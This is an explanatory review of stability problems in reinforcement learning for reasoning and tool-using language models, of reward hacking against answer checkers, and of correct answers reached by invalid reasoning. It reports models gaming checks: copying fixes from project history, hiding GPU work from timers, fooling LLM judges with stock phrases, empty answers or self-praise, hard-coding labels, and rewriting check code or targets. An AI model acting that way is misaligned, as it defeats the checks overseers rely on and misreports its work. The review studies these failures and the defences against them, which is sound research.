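Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), developed by the Qwen team at Alibaba, clips whole responses. In place of a separate ratio for each token, it uses the geometric mean of all the token ratios in the response:

s = ( π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x) )^(1/|y|)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response. If one token in a 4,000-token response doubles in probability and the others don't change, s rises by only about 0.017%. The clipping limits are therefore narrow, at 0.03% below 1 and 0.04% above. Every token in a response gets the same weight, and if a response goes beyond the limit, all its tokens are excluded together. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but learned more from the same compute. Dong and colleagues found no abnormal growth in the discrepancy with GSPO.

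Starting from that stable baseline, they multiplied the weight of every token with a probability below 0.1 by 3, 2 or 1.2. Even the smallest multiplier made the discrepancy grow again and accuracy deteriorate irreversibly, and larger multipliers made the discrepancy grow faster. Setting the weight of these rare tokens to zero had the same effect, so weighting them either more or less than other tokens caused the harm. Random weights, drawn independently for each token with a standard deviation of 0.2, did not make the discrepancy grow.

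This is good evidence of causation, at least for this model and set-up. It also bears on why GSPO works. Zheng and colleagues attribute the instability to the high-variance noise that single-token ratios add to the gradient, but in the test by Dong and colleagues, a consistent bias did harm while pure noise did not. However, the noise they injected was modest and unrelated to the text, so the variance explanation may still hold where token ratios vary more.

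The engine samples tokens too often when it happens to give them too much probability, which pushes ρ below 1, especially for rare tokens. A larger discrepancy strengthens this distortion, which can then enlarge the discrepancy further. Dong and colleagues think this loop explains why restarting from an earlier checkpoint doesn't rescue a failing run.

Mixture-of-experts models are more fragile because a tiny numerical difference can make the router send a token to different experts, and the token's probability can then jump. Zheng and colleagues found that after a single update of a 48-layer model, about 10% of the experts activated for the same response had changed. GRPO converged properly on this model only with routing replay, a workaround in which the trainer stores the earlier choice of experts and reuses it when computing the ratios. GSPO trained without it.

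Dong and colleagues found that, over the same range of steps, the discrepancy rose by 88% in the mixture-of-experts model, from 0.0142 to 0.0266, and by 2% in a dense model with 7 billion parameters. The models also differed in size and training data, so the architecture doesn't explain all of the difference.

### Stale weights

Many systems deliberately widen the gap to avoid idle hardware, letting the inference engine generate with old weights while the trainer keeps updating the model. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, split the total error into a numerical discrepancy, measured at identical weights, and a policy lag caused by old weights. They trained small dense models for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The numerical discrepancy stayed nearly constant, while the policy lag grew because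 each biased update enlarged the next one.

Dong and colleagues found growth at identical weights, which seems to contradict the constant numerical part, though their dense model showed barely any growth. The two results are compatible if large growth occurs mainly in mixture-of-experts models or in longer training.

The distinction matters in practice, because a correction that works for one source can fail for the other. Li and colleagues tested two. One is truncated importance sampling with a cap of 2. The other, score centering, removes a bias that appears whenever the wrong distribution does the sampling. Under the policy's own probabilities, the pushes on all possible next tokens cancel if the advantage is the same whichever token comes next. Under the engine's probabilities they don't quite cancel, and the remainder pulls the policy towards the engine after a promising opening and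 away from it after an error. Score centering subtracts this remainder at every position. The table gives test accuracy for a 0.6-billion-parameter model that started at 8.2%:

| Correction | Low-precision engine | Engine with stale weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |
| No mismatch to correct | 46.5% | 46.5% |

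Centering fully repaired the effect of low precision, but no correction fully repaired staleness. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, importance sampling stopped working at step 11, when a few large ratios dominated the batch and it held less information than an equally weighted batch half its size. Li and colleagues therefore refresh the engine's weights whenever a batch falls below that threshold. This prevented collapses on the larger model that corrections to individual tokens had not prevented.

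Developers have tested other corrections on mixture-of-experts models. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a few tokens in these models have extreme ratios. It caps the ratio more tightly where the policy is confident, which gave the best average on three such models. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces GRPO's average over tokens with a geometric mean, which makes gradient norms steadier. Some of these methods are now routine. *Thomson* (2026), a training report on a mixture-of-experts model, combines GSPO with unequal clipping limits and takes the old probabilities from the inference engine instead of recomputing them in the trainer.

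### Collapse in tool-using agents

Training collapses more readily for agents that call tools over several turns than for models that only write out a solution. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to answer questions with a search engine, using a reward that depended on the final answer. Under GRPO, all four runs collapsed to zero reward within 300 steps.

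The logs of a 3-billion-parameter run show that the policy began giving less and less probability to its own correct responses well before that, from about step 60, while the reward was still rising. After step 120, the probabilities fell sharply, the gradient surged and the model began producing nonsense.

Deng and colleagues trace this instability to correct actions inside failed rollouts. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong rollouts opened with a search that retrieved the same documents as a successful one. GRPO penalized those searches along with the wrong answers, and because the wrong and right rollouts began so similarly, the penalty also affected the right ones. The text returned by the search engine added to the instability. Because the model had not written that text and it was unlike the model's own output, the model gave low probabilities to the words it generated next, and low-probability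 tokens produce large gradients.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* supplies a formula for a related failure. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) adds up the advantages that a group gives to all the tokens in its tool calls. With advantages balanced across turns, as in the version of GRPO it studies, the sum has the same sign as

(tool tokens per turn in correct rollouts) − (tool tokens per turn in wrong rollouts)

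If correct rollouts average 40 tool calls and wrong ones 60, training discourages tool calls overall, even when most rollouts are correct. Wrong rollouts tend to contain more calls because the policy retries after a failed call, and each retry is penalized along with the wrong answer. Giving every token equal weight, which had stabilized the *DAPO* run, makes this worse because long wrong rollouts then count for more. In a run with Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose, then fell below that of a model without tools. The policy called tools about as often as before, but fewer of the calls ran successfully.

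Some collapses have more to do with format than with credit assignment. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that collapsed during training, until most of its outputs were only a marker opening a tool call followed immediately by one ending the turn. The model still worked fairly well when they changed the prompt format, so it had kept the underlying skill. Training it on example tool calls beforehand prevented the collapse. *SimpleTIR* (2025) instead discards rollouts containing a turn with neither complete code nor a final answer.

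### How much a step-level signal would fix

Outcome rewards are at fault in both the search-agent collapse and the penalties on tool calls. A reliable judge of individual steps would have scored the opening searches well. *Turn-PPO* (2025) also supports this explanation. Several changes to GRPO, including more varied batches, failed to stop its agents from crashing. The paper attributes much of the problem to noisy advantage estimates, and instead estimates a separate advantage for each turn. Deng and colleagues note that PPO, whose second network estimates the chance of success along the way, stays comparatively stable in search training.

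The case for blaming final-answer rewards is much weaker for entropy collapse. Entropy also collapsed under PRIME, one of the three algorithms in the experiments by Cui and colleagues, and *RSPO* (2026) describes PRIME as continually updating a model that supplies process rewards. Like a final-answer reward, a step score can favour the already likely option and so lower entropy.

Perfect step scores would not fix the problems caused by numerical precision, stale weights and clipping. Dong and colleagues use "token-level credit misalignment" to mean the distorted weights that software and clipping put on each token, not the credit-assignment problem. Step rewards would change the advantages inside X, but under the formula this would not necessarily remove the covariance with 1/ρ.

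The analysis by Li and colleagues is a partial exception. The bias that score centering removes is proportional to the average advantage at each point in the text. GRPO makes this average zero only over the whole problem. Using an accurate estimate of the chance of success at each point as the baseline would make it zero everywhere and remove the bias. Step-level information would therefore help, although score centering removes the bias without it.

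Fixes that keep the outcome reward have made training much more stable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero completed its long training run without step-level rewards. Zheng and colleagues report stable training throughout with GSPO and used it for the Qwen3 models. GSPO was not enough to stabilize training for search agents, so Deng and colleagues added a penalty for updates that make an action from a successful rollout less likely. At full strength, the penalty kept all four runs stable, while a penalty one-twentieth as strong only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220. With the full penalty, the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model averaged 48.3% on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for the best GRPO checkpoint before the collapse and 43.9% for the best competing method with denser rewards. The method with denser rewards also differed in other ways, so its lower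 score does not show that outcome rewards are better.

Final answers can also provide some of the missing information about individual steps. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* compares the average reward of rollouts that used a tool with that of rollouts on the same problem that didn't, and uses the difference to encourage or discourage the decision to call a tool. It also cancels any net penalty on tool calls and replays calls from successful rollouts. Without any grading of individual steps, these changes together raised average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 4.6 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points for a 3-billion-parameter model.

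## Amodei et al.'s causes of reward hacking, applied to an answer checker

Even a stable training run goes wrong if the answer checker rewards the wrong thing. Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The best-known account of its causes, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), predates reasoning models and describes reward hacking as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot that can close its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no messes, or make new messes if it is rewarded for each one it cleans up.

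Amodei and colleagues argue that wrong objectives have general causes, and they list six, rather than treating each case as a one-off mistake to be fixed by correcting the reward. They also point out that, for the agent, an exploit is "a valid strategy like any other for achieving reward". This is true of GRPO, which gives a rollout that fooled the checker the same advantage as one that solved the problem.

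The 2016 section on reward hacking does not discuss final-answer rewards for reasoning, the kinds of training collapse seen in RLVR, or step-level rewards. Later researchers connected it to answer checkers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), for example, cites Amodei et al. for the general idea of loopholes in an objective and treats defects in a checker's code as one concrete class of loophole.

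### Partially observed goals

Designers rarely have a perfect measure of success, so they reward a partial one, such as the number of messes a robot's camera detects. In theory, there is always a reward based only on the agent's actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective, but Amodei and colleagues note that this reward is often too complicated to use.

An answer checker also has a partial view, because it receives the answer or the finished code but usually no information about how the policy produced it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a training report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes the consequences for software repair. Developers build these tasks by restoring a public project to the version before a bug was fixed, giving the agent the bug report, and running tests that the real fix passes. The real fix is often still online, and some agents found it and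 built their patches from it. These patches passed the tests, which could not distinguish debugging from copying.

*Maco-RL* (2026) reports the same behavior in early training runs, where agents recovered fixes from the project's history or from leftover copies of the finished code. *LEGO-RL* (2026) found that agents read the project history at rates between 4.6% and 20.5% before it added defenses. In mathematics, the equivalent is a correct number at the end of an invalid argument.

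### Complicated systems

Amodei and colleagues argue that a workable hack becomes more likely as the agent and its available strategies grow more complex, just as a long program is likely to contain more bugs than a short one. A rule that compares two numbers leaves little room for hacks, but a test harness that compiles, runs and times a program leaves much more.

*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes training a model to write fast programs for graphics processors, with a reward based on measured speed. The test harness timed only the processor's main queue of work. Of the model's 250 programs, 82 moved work to other queues, where the timer missed it, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. *Kevin* (2025) reports a different bug in the same benchmark. The tested program could reuse memory that still held the reference program's output, so it could pass the correctness check after computing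 only part of the result. Running the tested program first fixed this.

A policy can learn to exploit such bugs without understanding the harness, as long as an occasional rollout triggers one by chance and gets a high reward.

### Abstract rewards

Some goals, such as a clean office or an adequate explanation, are too abstract to judge with a simple rule, so the designer needs a learned model. Amodei and colleagues warn that neural networks can give absurdly high scores to unusual inputs. The same problem arises whenever a language model checks a reasoning model's answer against the reference.

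Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this kind of reward hacking by accident. In one of their RLVR runs, Qwen2.5-72B judged each response by comparing it with the reference answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of stock opening phrases with no solution, and the judge kept marking them as correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of flawed checkers, reports that 94% of the outputs became the same phrase.

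Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten empty responses, including single punctuation marks. On a set of general questions, the judges accepted them at these average rates:

| Judge | Empty responses accepted |
| --- | --- |
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% |
| o1 | 0.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% |

The larger Qwen model did much worse than the smaller one, so size alone does not protect a judge. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may behave differently.

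Policies can also learn to exploit a language model judge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a policy trained to predict how a computer would respond to an agent's actions, such as what a terminal would print. The judge scored each prediction on five qualities. The policy began inserting remarks that the operation had succeeded and every field was correct, and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. This raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate.

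### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more. This correlation breaks only under strong optimization, where a robot rewarded for bleach consumption can pour the bleach down the drain.

Unit tests are vulnerable to the same problem. Programs that pass a sensible set of tests usually work, partly because programmers seldom write code just to satisfy the tests. But a leap-year function tested only on 1996, 1999 and 2000 could pass by storing the three correct answers. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists such special-casing as a known hack in software tasks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) extends the category to code tailored to sample inputs, file names or expected strings.

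*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied special-casing in logic puzzles. The model reads descriptions of trains, some labeled eastbound and some westbound, and must find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker tests whether the rule gives every listed train the right label. Some models just listed the labels (train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound), which passes without any rule. Others wrote the list in the form of a rule by naming individual cars.

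To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and checked the same output again. Renaming breaks a list of names but not a rule about red cars. They then trained two copies of a model identically except for the checker. With the original checker, a gap between the reward and the score on renamed puzzles opened midway through training and kept widening. With renaming built into the checker, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the checker caused the behavior, although it comes from one type of puzzle and one pair of runs.

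Weak tests don't always lead to hacking. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Zhang on short Python problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. The weak tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2 points. The amount of wrongly rewarded code did not grow over 800 steps.

### Feedback loops

An advertising system that shows popular ads in larger type will make those ads even more popular. Amodei and colleagues treat this kind of feedback loop as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which part of the objective amplifies itself.

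Training without an answer key can create the same kind of loop. The trainer samples several rollouts, takes the most common answer as correct and rewards the rollouts that agree with it. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive an upper limit on how far one update can raise the probability p of the majority answer:

p_new = p·e^(1/β) / ( p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

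The formula multiplies the odds of the majority answer, correct or not, by e^(1/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. If e^(1/β) is 2, an answer that starts at 40% can reach 57% after one update, 73% after two and 84% after three. He et al. prove that if the majority answer never changes and every update raises its probability, the policy ends up giving that answer every time.

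Rewarding the model's most common answer can still help at first, because that answer is often right. The rewards can also be more accurate than the majority answers they are based on. Suppose the correct answer is 13 and eight rollouts give 12 twice, 13 once and five other answers once each. The trainer wrongly takes 12 as correct, but five of the eight rollouts still correctly get zero. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zuo and colleagues found that only 37% of majority answers were correct at the start of one run, yet 92% of the rewards were. This advantage shrinks as the policy converges on one answer, and if all eight rollouts give 12, every reward is wrong.

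He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way on competition mathematics. Early in training, it matched or beat a model trained with the real answers on three benchmarks. The majority-vote reward then kept rising while accuracy fell, and the share of correct rewards dropped from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps. They also varied four training settings across five kinds of self-generated reward, including rewards for the model's own confidence. Nearly all the runs eventually deteriorated, and even the most stable settings collapsed by about step 1,000. Rewarding the raw probability of a response tended to produce very short outputs, while rewarding low entropy often led to repetitive padding.

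In 22 of 25 runs that each trained on a single problem and rewarded low entropy, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. Training remained stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. Self-generated rewards may therefore be usable for brief training on a small set of problems.

An outside check can break the loop. In *JURY-RL*, which Gupta and Joshi survey, the majority answer had to pass a check by Lean, a formal proof system. One of the three models averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks when trained this way, and 35.56 when trained on the real answers.

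### Environmental embedding

In reinforcement learning theory, the reward comes from outside the agent, but in practice some physical device or program has to compute it. An agent with a wide enough range of actions may be able to change it. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a board-game player that tampers with the sensor counting its score. They consider this kind of tampering, often called wireheading, particularly hard to prevent.

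*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment for measuring reward hacking. The policy has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file with the numbers and the target and another with the code that checks the solution, and it can change both. The training reward depends on whether the check passes. A separate calculation, not used in training, tests the solution against the original problem.

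Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, two learned to hack and the other six improved at the puzzle even though the loophole was open. One of the two, a 3-billion-parameter model, hacked about 61% of the problems in the final evaluation. Its hacks always changed the target to a number it could already reach. A larger model learned to replace the checking code, but only after fine-tuning on another model's solutions, about 1% of which contained hacks. Replacing the checking code matches the 2016 description more closely, though changing the target defeats the check just as completely.

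### Errors of rule-based and model-based checkers

Rule-based checkers for mathematics err mostly by rejecting correct answers. If the key lists 0.5, a simple string comparison rejects 1/2. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers on four sets of mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they recognized only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set. On general science questions, one of the checkers recognized just 47%. The checkers also missed more correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solved problems with more complicated answers.

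A checker's accuracy depends heavily on its configuration. In an audit by Xin, which Gupta and Joshi survey, four common set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same mathematically equivalent rewrites. One checker also accepted wrong answers that were off by one whenever the correct value was 10,000 or more.

Language models handle varied notation better but often accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report a direct comparison by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a standard benchmark, along with results by El Mansouri and colleagues for a reward model tested on different data. The last column subtracts the acceptance rate for wrong answers from the rate for correct ones:

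| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in acceptance rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | 10.4% | 0% | 89.6 points |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% | 50.2 points |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | 39.2% | 2.0% | 58.8 points |

The reward model shows that learned checkers don't always err towards acceptance. Programs don't always err towards rejection either. Rajan found wrong patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks in a standard software benchmark. When language models wrote additional tests to close these gaps, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference patch. Even Lean can certify only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

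The difference in acceptance rates matters because it determines how much signal survives when errors are random. If a is the share of wrong answers accepted and b the share of correct answers rejected, then

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward

Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its baseline cancels the constant a and leaves the true signal multiplied by 1 − a − b. About 90% of the signal remains with the rules in the table, compared with about 50% with the language model.

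Policies can learn even when many rewards are randomly wrong. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which cuts the average reward gap between correct and incorrect answers to 0.2 of its original size. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model of similar size collapsed with only 30% reversed, so this tolerance depends on the model.

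Wrong acceptances do more harm than wrong rejections. In the crate example, two of eight rollouts were correct. If the checker rejects one of them, its advantage changes from +1.73 to −0.38, and training no longer reinforces it. If the checker instead accepts one of the six wrong rollouts, its advantage changes from −0.58 to +1.29, and training reinforces whatever led the checker to accept it. Rad and colleagues compared checkers with the same factor of 0.3 on code generation. The score was 16.0 when most errors were rejections and 14.6 when most were acceptances, compared with 20.8 for a clean checker.

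The worst errors are wrong acceptances that the policy can trigger reliably. Egashira and colleagues built an artificial checker that accepted any response containing a particular word. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. Wrong rejections also push the policy to adapt, but often harmlessly, for example by putting the answer in the format the checker expects.

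Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. This fits these experiments well, but the evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

Huang and colleagues show why accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to choosing a checker. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with rules alone and with hybrid checkers, in which a language model reviewed every answer the rules rejected. Adding an off-the-shelf model with 1.5 billion parameters raised the average on six benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3, but training took 25.7% longer. They then fine-tuned that model to judge answers more accurately. The fine-tuned model did better on the fixed set, but after about 450 training steps the policy began to exploit it by answering with a single symbol or a long stretch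 of gibberish, which it accepted as correct. The reward rose sharply while real accuracy fell, and the best checkpoint averaged only 55.6.

The rewards from a checker that gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning stayed within 0.004 of those from GPT-4o, the reference. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more opportunity to influence the verdict.

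Huang and colleagues' attacks on Qwen2.5-72B succeeded only about 1% of the time, while Zhao and colleagues fooled the same model with around half of their empty responses. The prompts may explain much of the difference. Zhao and colleagues showed the judge the question as well as the reference answer, and found that leaving out the question made the judge much harder to fool. Huang and colleagues describe adding the question only for the fine-tuned checkers.

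### The ten proposed remedies

Amodei and colleagues also proposed ten remedies, which they described as preliminary. Some are now routine in training with answer checkers, while others have little use there:

| Remedy | Idea | Present use with answer checkers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful engineering | Test the reward code and keep the agent away from it | Standard for coding tasks |
| Multiple rewards | Combine several measures of success | Common |
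| Counterexample resistance | Train learned rewards on inputs that fool them | Used to harden model judges |
| Adversarial reward functions | Let the reward actively look for exploits | Mostly experimental |
| Trip wires | Leave a loophole open and monitor it | Mostly for research and diagnosis |
| Reward pretraining | Fix a learned reward before training starts | Common, but policies exploit fixed judges |
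| Reward capping | Limit the maximum reward | Built into rewards of 1 or 0 |
| Adversarial blinding | Prevent the agent from learning how its reward arises | Survives loosely as hidden tests |
| Model lookahead | Penalize plans to overwrite the reward | Poor fit, since GRPO does not plan with a model of the environment |
| Variable indifference | Stop the agent from trying to influence chosen variables | More a goal than a method |

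Careful engineering has had the most practical influence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing each patch in a separate environment, so that changes the agent made to its own workspace can't affect the checker, and removing later project history that could reveal the solution. *LEGO-RL* withholds the tests until grading and reverses any changes to test files. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* recommends fuzzing a checker before training by feeding it many unusual outputs to see which it grades incorrectly. For agents that use tools, Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Thaman where stricter graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success on the tasks. Amodei and colleagues warned that engineering would not catch every bug, and most of these defenses target leaks that developers had already discovered.

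Multiple rewards help only if the developer combines them well. The hybrid checker in Huang and colleagues' experiments rewards an answer if either the rules or the language model accepts it, so exploiting either one is enough. In the Beam system, a patch must pass the tests and then a language model's check for signs of hacking. This is harder to exploit but adds the judge's false alarms. *Qwen-AgentWorld* weights the judge's score and a rule-based check 9 to 1. Its team says self-praise cannot influence the rule-based check, and also limits what text reaches the judge. Adding more judges may help less than it seems to, because their mistakes overlap. Kohli found that nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent judges.

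The original idea behind adversarial reward functions was a reward that acts as an agent, searching for cases where the system claims success but a human would disagree. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) tests a related idea on the Countdown-Code puzzles. A second network, trained alongside the policy, learns to distinguish the policy's outputs from human solutions, and the policy earns extra reward for outputs that look human. With the ordinary reward alone, the policy quickly learned to alter the test file. The second network discouraged this, probably because it learned to recognize common hacks as machine-written. The method needs human examples of good behavior. Amodei and colleagues also warned that the checking agent must be more powerful than the agent it checks.

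*Countdown-Code* resembles a trip wire because it leaves a loophole open and records when a policy uses it, though a real trip wire would also stop the agent. Amodei and colleagues noted that a capable agent might recognize a trip wire and avoid it while misbehaving less visibly elsewhere.

To make judges resistant to counterexamples, Zhao and colleagues added the opening sentences of 20,000 solutions, labeled as wrong answers, to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judges accepted almost none of the empty responses, including kinds absent from the training data. But Zhao and colleagues tested these judges only on fixed responses, not as the reward in a training run. *AdvJudge-Zero*, another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, tested hardened judges during training. Hardening prevented all eight collapses caused by wrong acceptances, but a fresh search found new inputs that the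 judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

### Sparse and dense rewards in the 2016 paper

The 2016 paper comes closest to the debate over outcome and process rewards in its section on scalable oversight, the problem of training an agent when the true objective takes too much time or effort to evaluate often. A user could inspect an office for hours each time a robot cleans it, but the designer will probably settle for a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible.

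One proposal, for agents that see their true reward on only a small fraction of steps or attempts, is to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions everywhere else. As in a process reward model, a learned score fills in for missing rewards. But the proposal is meant to limit resource-intensive evaluations, whereas the final check in RLVR takes little enough compute to run on every rollout.

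The other relevant proposal is hierarchical reinforcement learning. A top-level agent makes a few broad decisions and may learn from very sparse rewards, because it delegates the details to sub-agents. It gives each sub-agent an artificial reward for completing its part, so the sub-agents get frequent feedback even if the overall reward is rare. Amodei and colleagues warn in a footnote that sub-agents may act in ways that don't serve the top-level agent's real goals. The paper does not compare final-answer rewards with rewards for reasoning steps, so it is not evidence that either works better.

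The claim that outcome-only rewards encourage bad reasoning comes from later work. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses "reward hacking" for models that reach correct answers through shortcuts or invalid reasoning, and tests a reward given only if every step is correct. This usage is a reasonable extension of the idea of partially observed goals, but a correct answer reached by a faulty argument is a false positive only if the designer wants valid reasoning as well as a correct answer.

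## Correct answers reached by invalid reasoning

Even an answer checker that makes no mistakes will reward false positives, which are correct answers reached by invalid reasoning. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model trained on final answers. The problem describes a process with three stages (a reflection, a shift and another reflection), states where a point is after six rounds of it, and asks where the point started. The model mistook each stage for a full round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Its answer was still right because any two rounds return the point to where it was. An outcome reward would therefore reinforce the mistake along with the rest of the solution.

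False positives tend to make up a larger share of the rewarded solutions on hard problems. Suppose sound reasoning solves a problem in 20 of 100 attempts, and 5% of the other 80 reach the right answer by luck. Then 24 attempts earn the reward, and 4 of them (17%) are unsound. On a harder problem, sound reasoning might succeed in only 2 attempts. If 5% of the other 98 still reach the right answer, about 71% of the rewarded attempts are unsound. The share rises because there are fewer sound solutions but about as many lucky ones. It would rise less if lucky answers also became rarer on harder problems, for example because the correct answers were long formulas.

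Human labels in the study by Mang and colleagues roughly fit this pattern. Annotators judged the reasoning unsound in 14% of correct answers on MATH500, the easiest of the four benchmarks, compared with 41% on AIME 2024, 45% on AMC 2023 and 53% on OlympiadBench. The rate does not follow difficulty exactly, since it was lower on AIME than on AMC even though AIME problems are harder.

### The Miracle Steps study

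Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO and an outcome reward. They then collected four responses to each of 170 problems. Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted a list of ways in which flawed reasoning had led to correct answers. Four annotators with mathematical training checked the responses, sorted the false positives into these types and described any that didn't fit. They discarded five problems, mostly because the solutions were beyond them or unclear. The final list has six types:

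| Type | Example | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without checking that it isn't 0, when the solution happens to be x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle Step | Writing the correct x = 1003 after some confused steps, with no derivation | 21 |
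| Unverified assumption | Assuming a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These types differ in seriousness. A reader could repair an unchecked division by adding one line, but a Miracle Step has no argument to repair. The measured share of false positives therefore depends on how strict the annotators are.

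To see how the model could jump to a correct answer, Mang and colleagues made it answer without writing any reasoning and searched for its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of problems with other false positives.

Mang and colleagues think memorization is a likely contributor. The model would have seen the problem and its answer during pretraining and, after failing to derive the answer, would write down what it remembers. Easy problems are an unlikely explanation, because the model solves fewer than 20% of the competition problems at the first attempt even with reasoning. Blind guessing is also unlikely, since AIME answers range from 0 to 999 and OlympiadBench answers include formulas and functions. But a model that partly works out a problem without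 writing anything down could produce the same pattern, and Mang and colleagues call the link to memorization correlational. Repeating the test on problems published after the model's pretraining would help separate memorization from unwritten reasoning.

Stronger models also produce false positives. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems that their model had solved only by unsound reasoning, and annotators checked one response per problem from each of four leading models of September 2025. The reasoning behind correct answers was unsound in 4 of 29 cases for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. The problems were chosen because they are prone to false positives, and o4-mini's terse solutions were hard to assess.

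### The rubric reward model

The remedy in the Miracle Steps study is a reward for the whole argument. For each training problem, Gemini-2.5-Pro writes a ten-point marking scheme, or rubric, that targets the failures in the table without prescribing one method of solution. It then marks sample solutions against the rubrics. Mang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce these marks, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning with the reward

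R = 1 − |predicted mark − Gemini's mark| / 10

The resulting rubric reward model takes a problem, its rubric and a solution, and returns a mark from 0 to 10. It detected false positives better than an existing process reward model, with an F1 score (which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.69 against 0.38. However, 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were false positives.

Mang and colleagues trained a second policy with the rubric mark in place of the outcome reward, keeping other settings the same. They measured the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a correct answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. On AIME 2024, this was 62.6% with the rubric reward and 26.7% with the outcome reward. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because longer solutions leave more room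 for harmless slips.

The improvement appears smaller in the human labels. Annotators judged the reasoning unsound in 152 of the outcome-trained policy's 403 correct answers (38%) and 153 of the rubric-trained policy's 457 (33%). The rubric reward added about 50 sound solutions but hardly changed the number of unsound ones. The count of Miracle Steps also excludes solutions that Gemini gave full marks, on the grounds that a rubric reward could not have caught them.

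Gemini judged solutions more strictly than people did. It accepted 9 of the 304 solutions that people rejected, and rejected 93 of the 555 that people accepted. Its error rates were similar for the two policies, so the comparison between them is probably fair even if the scores are too low.

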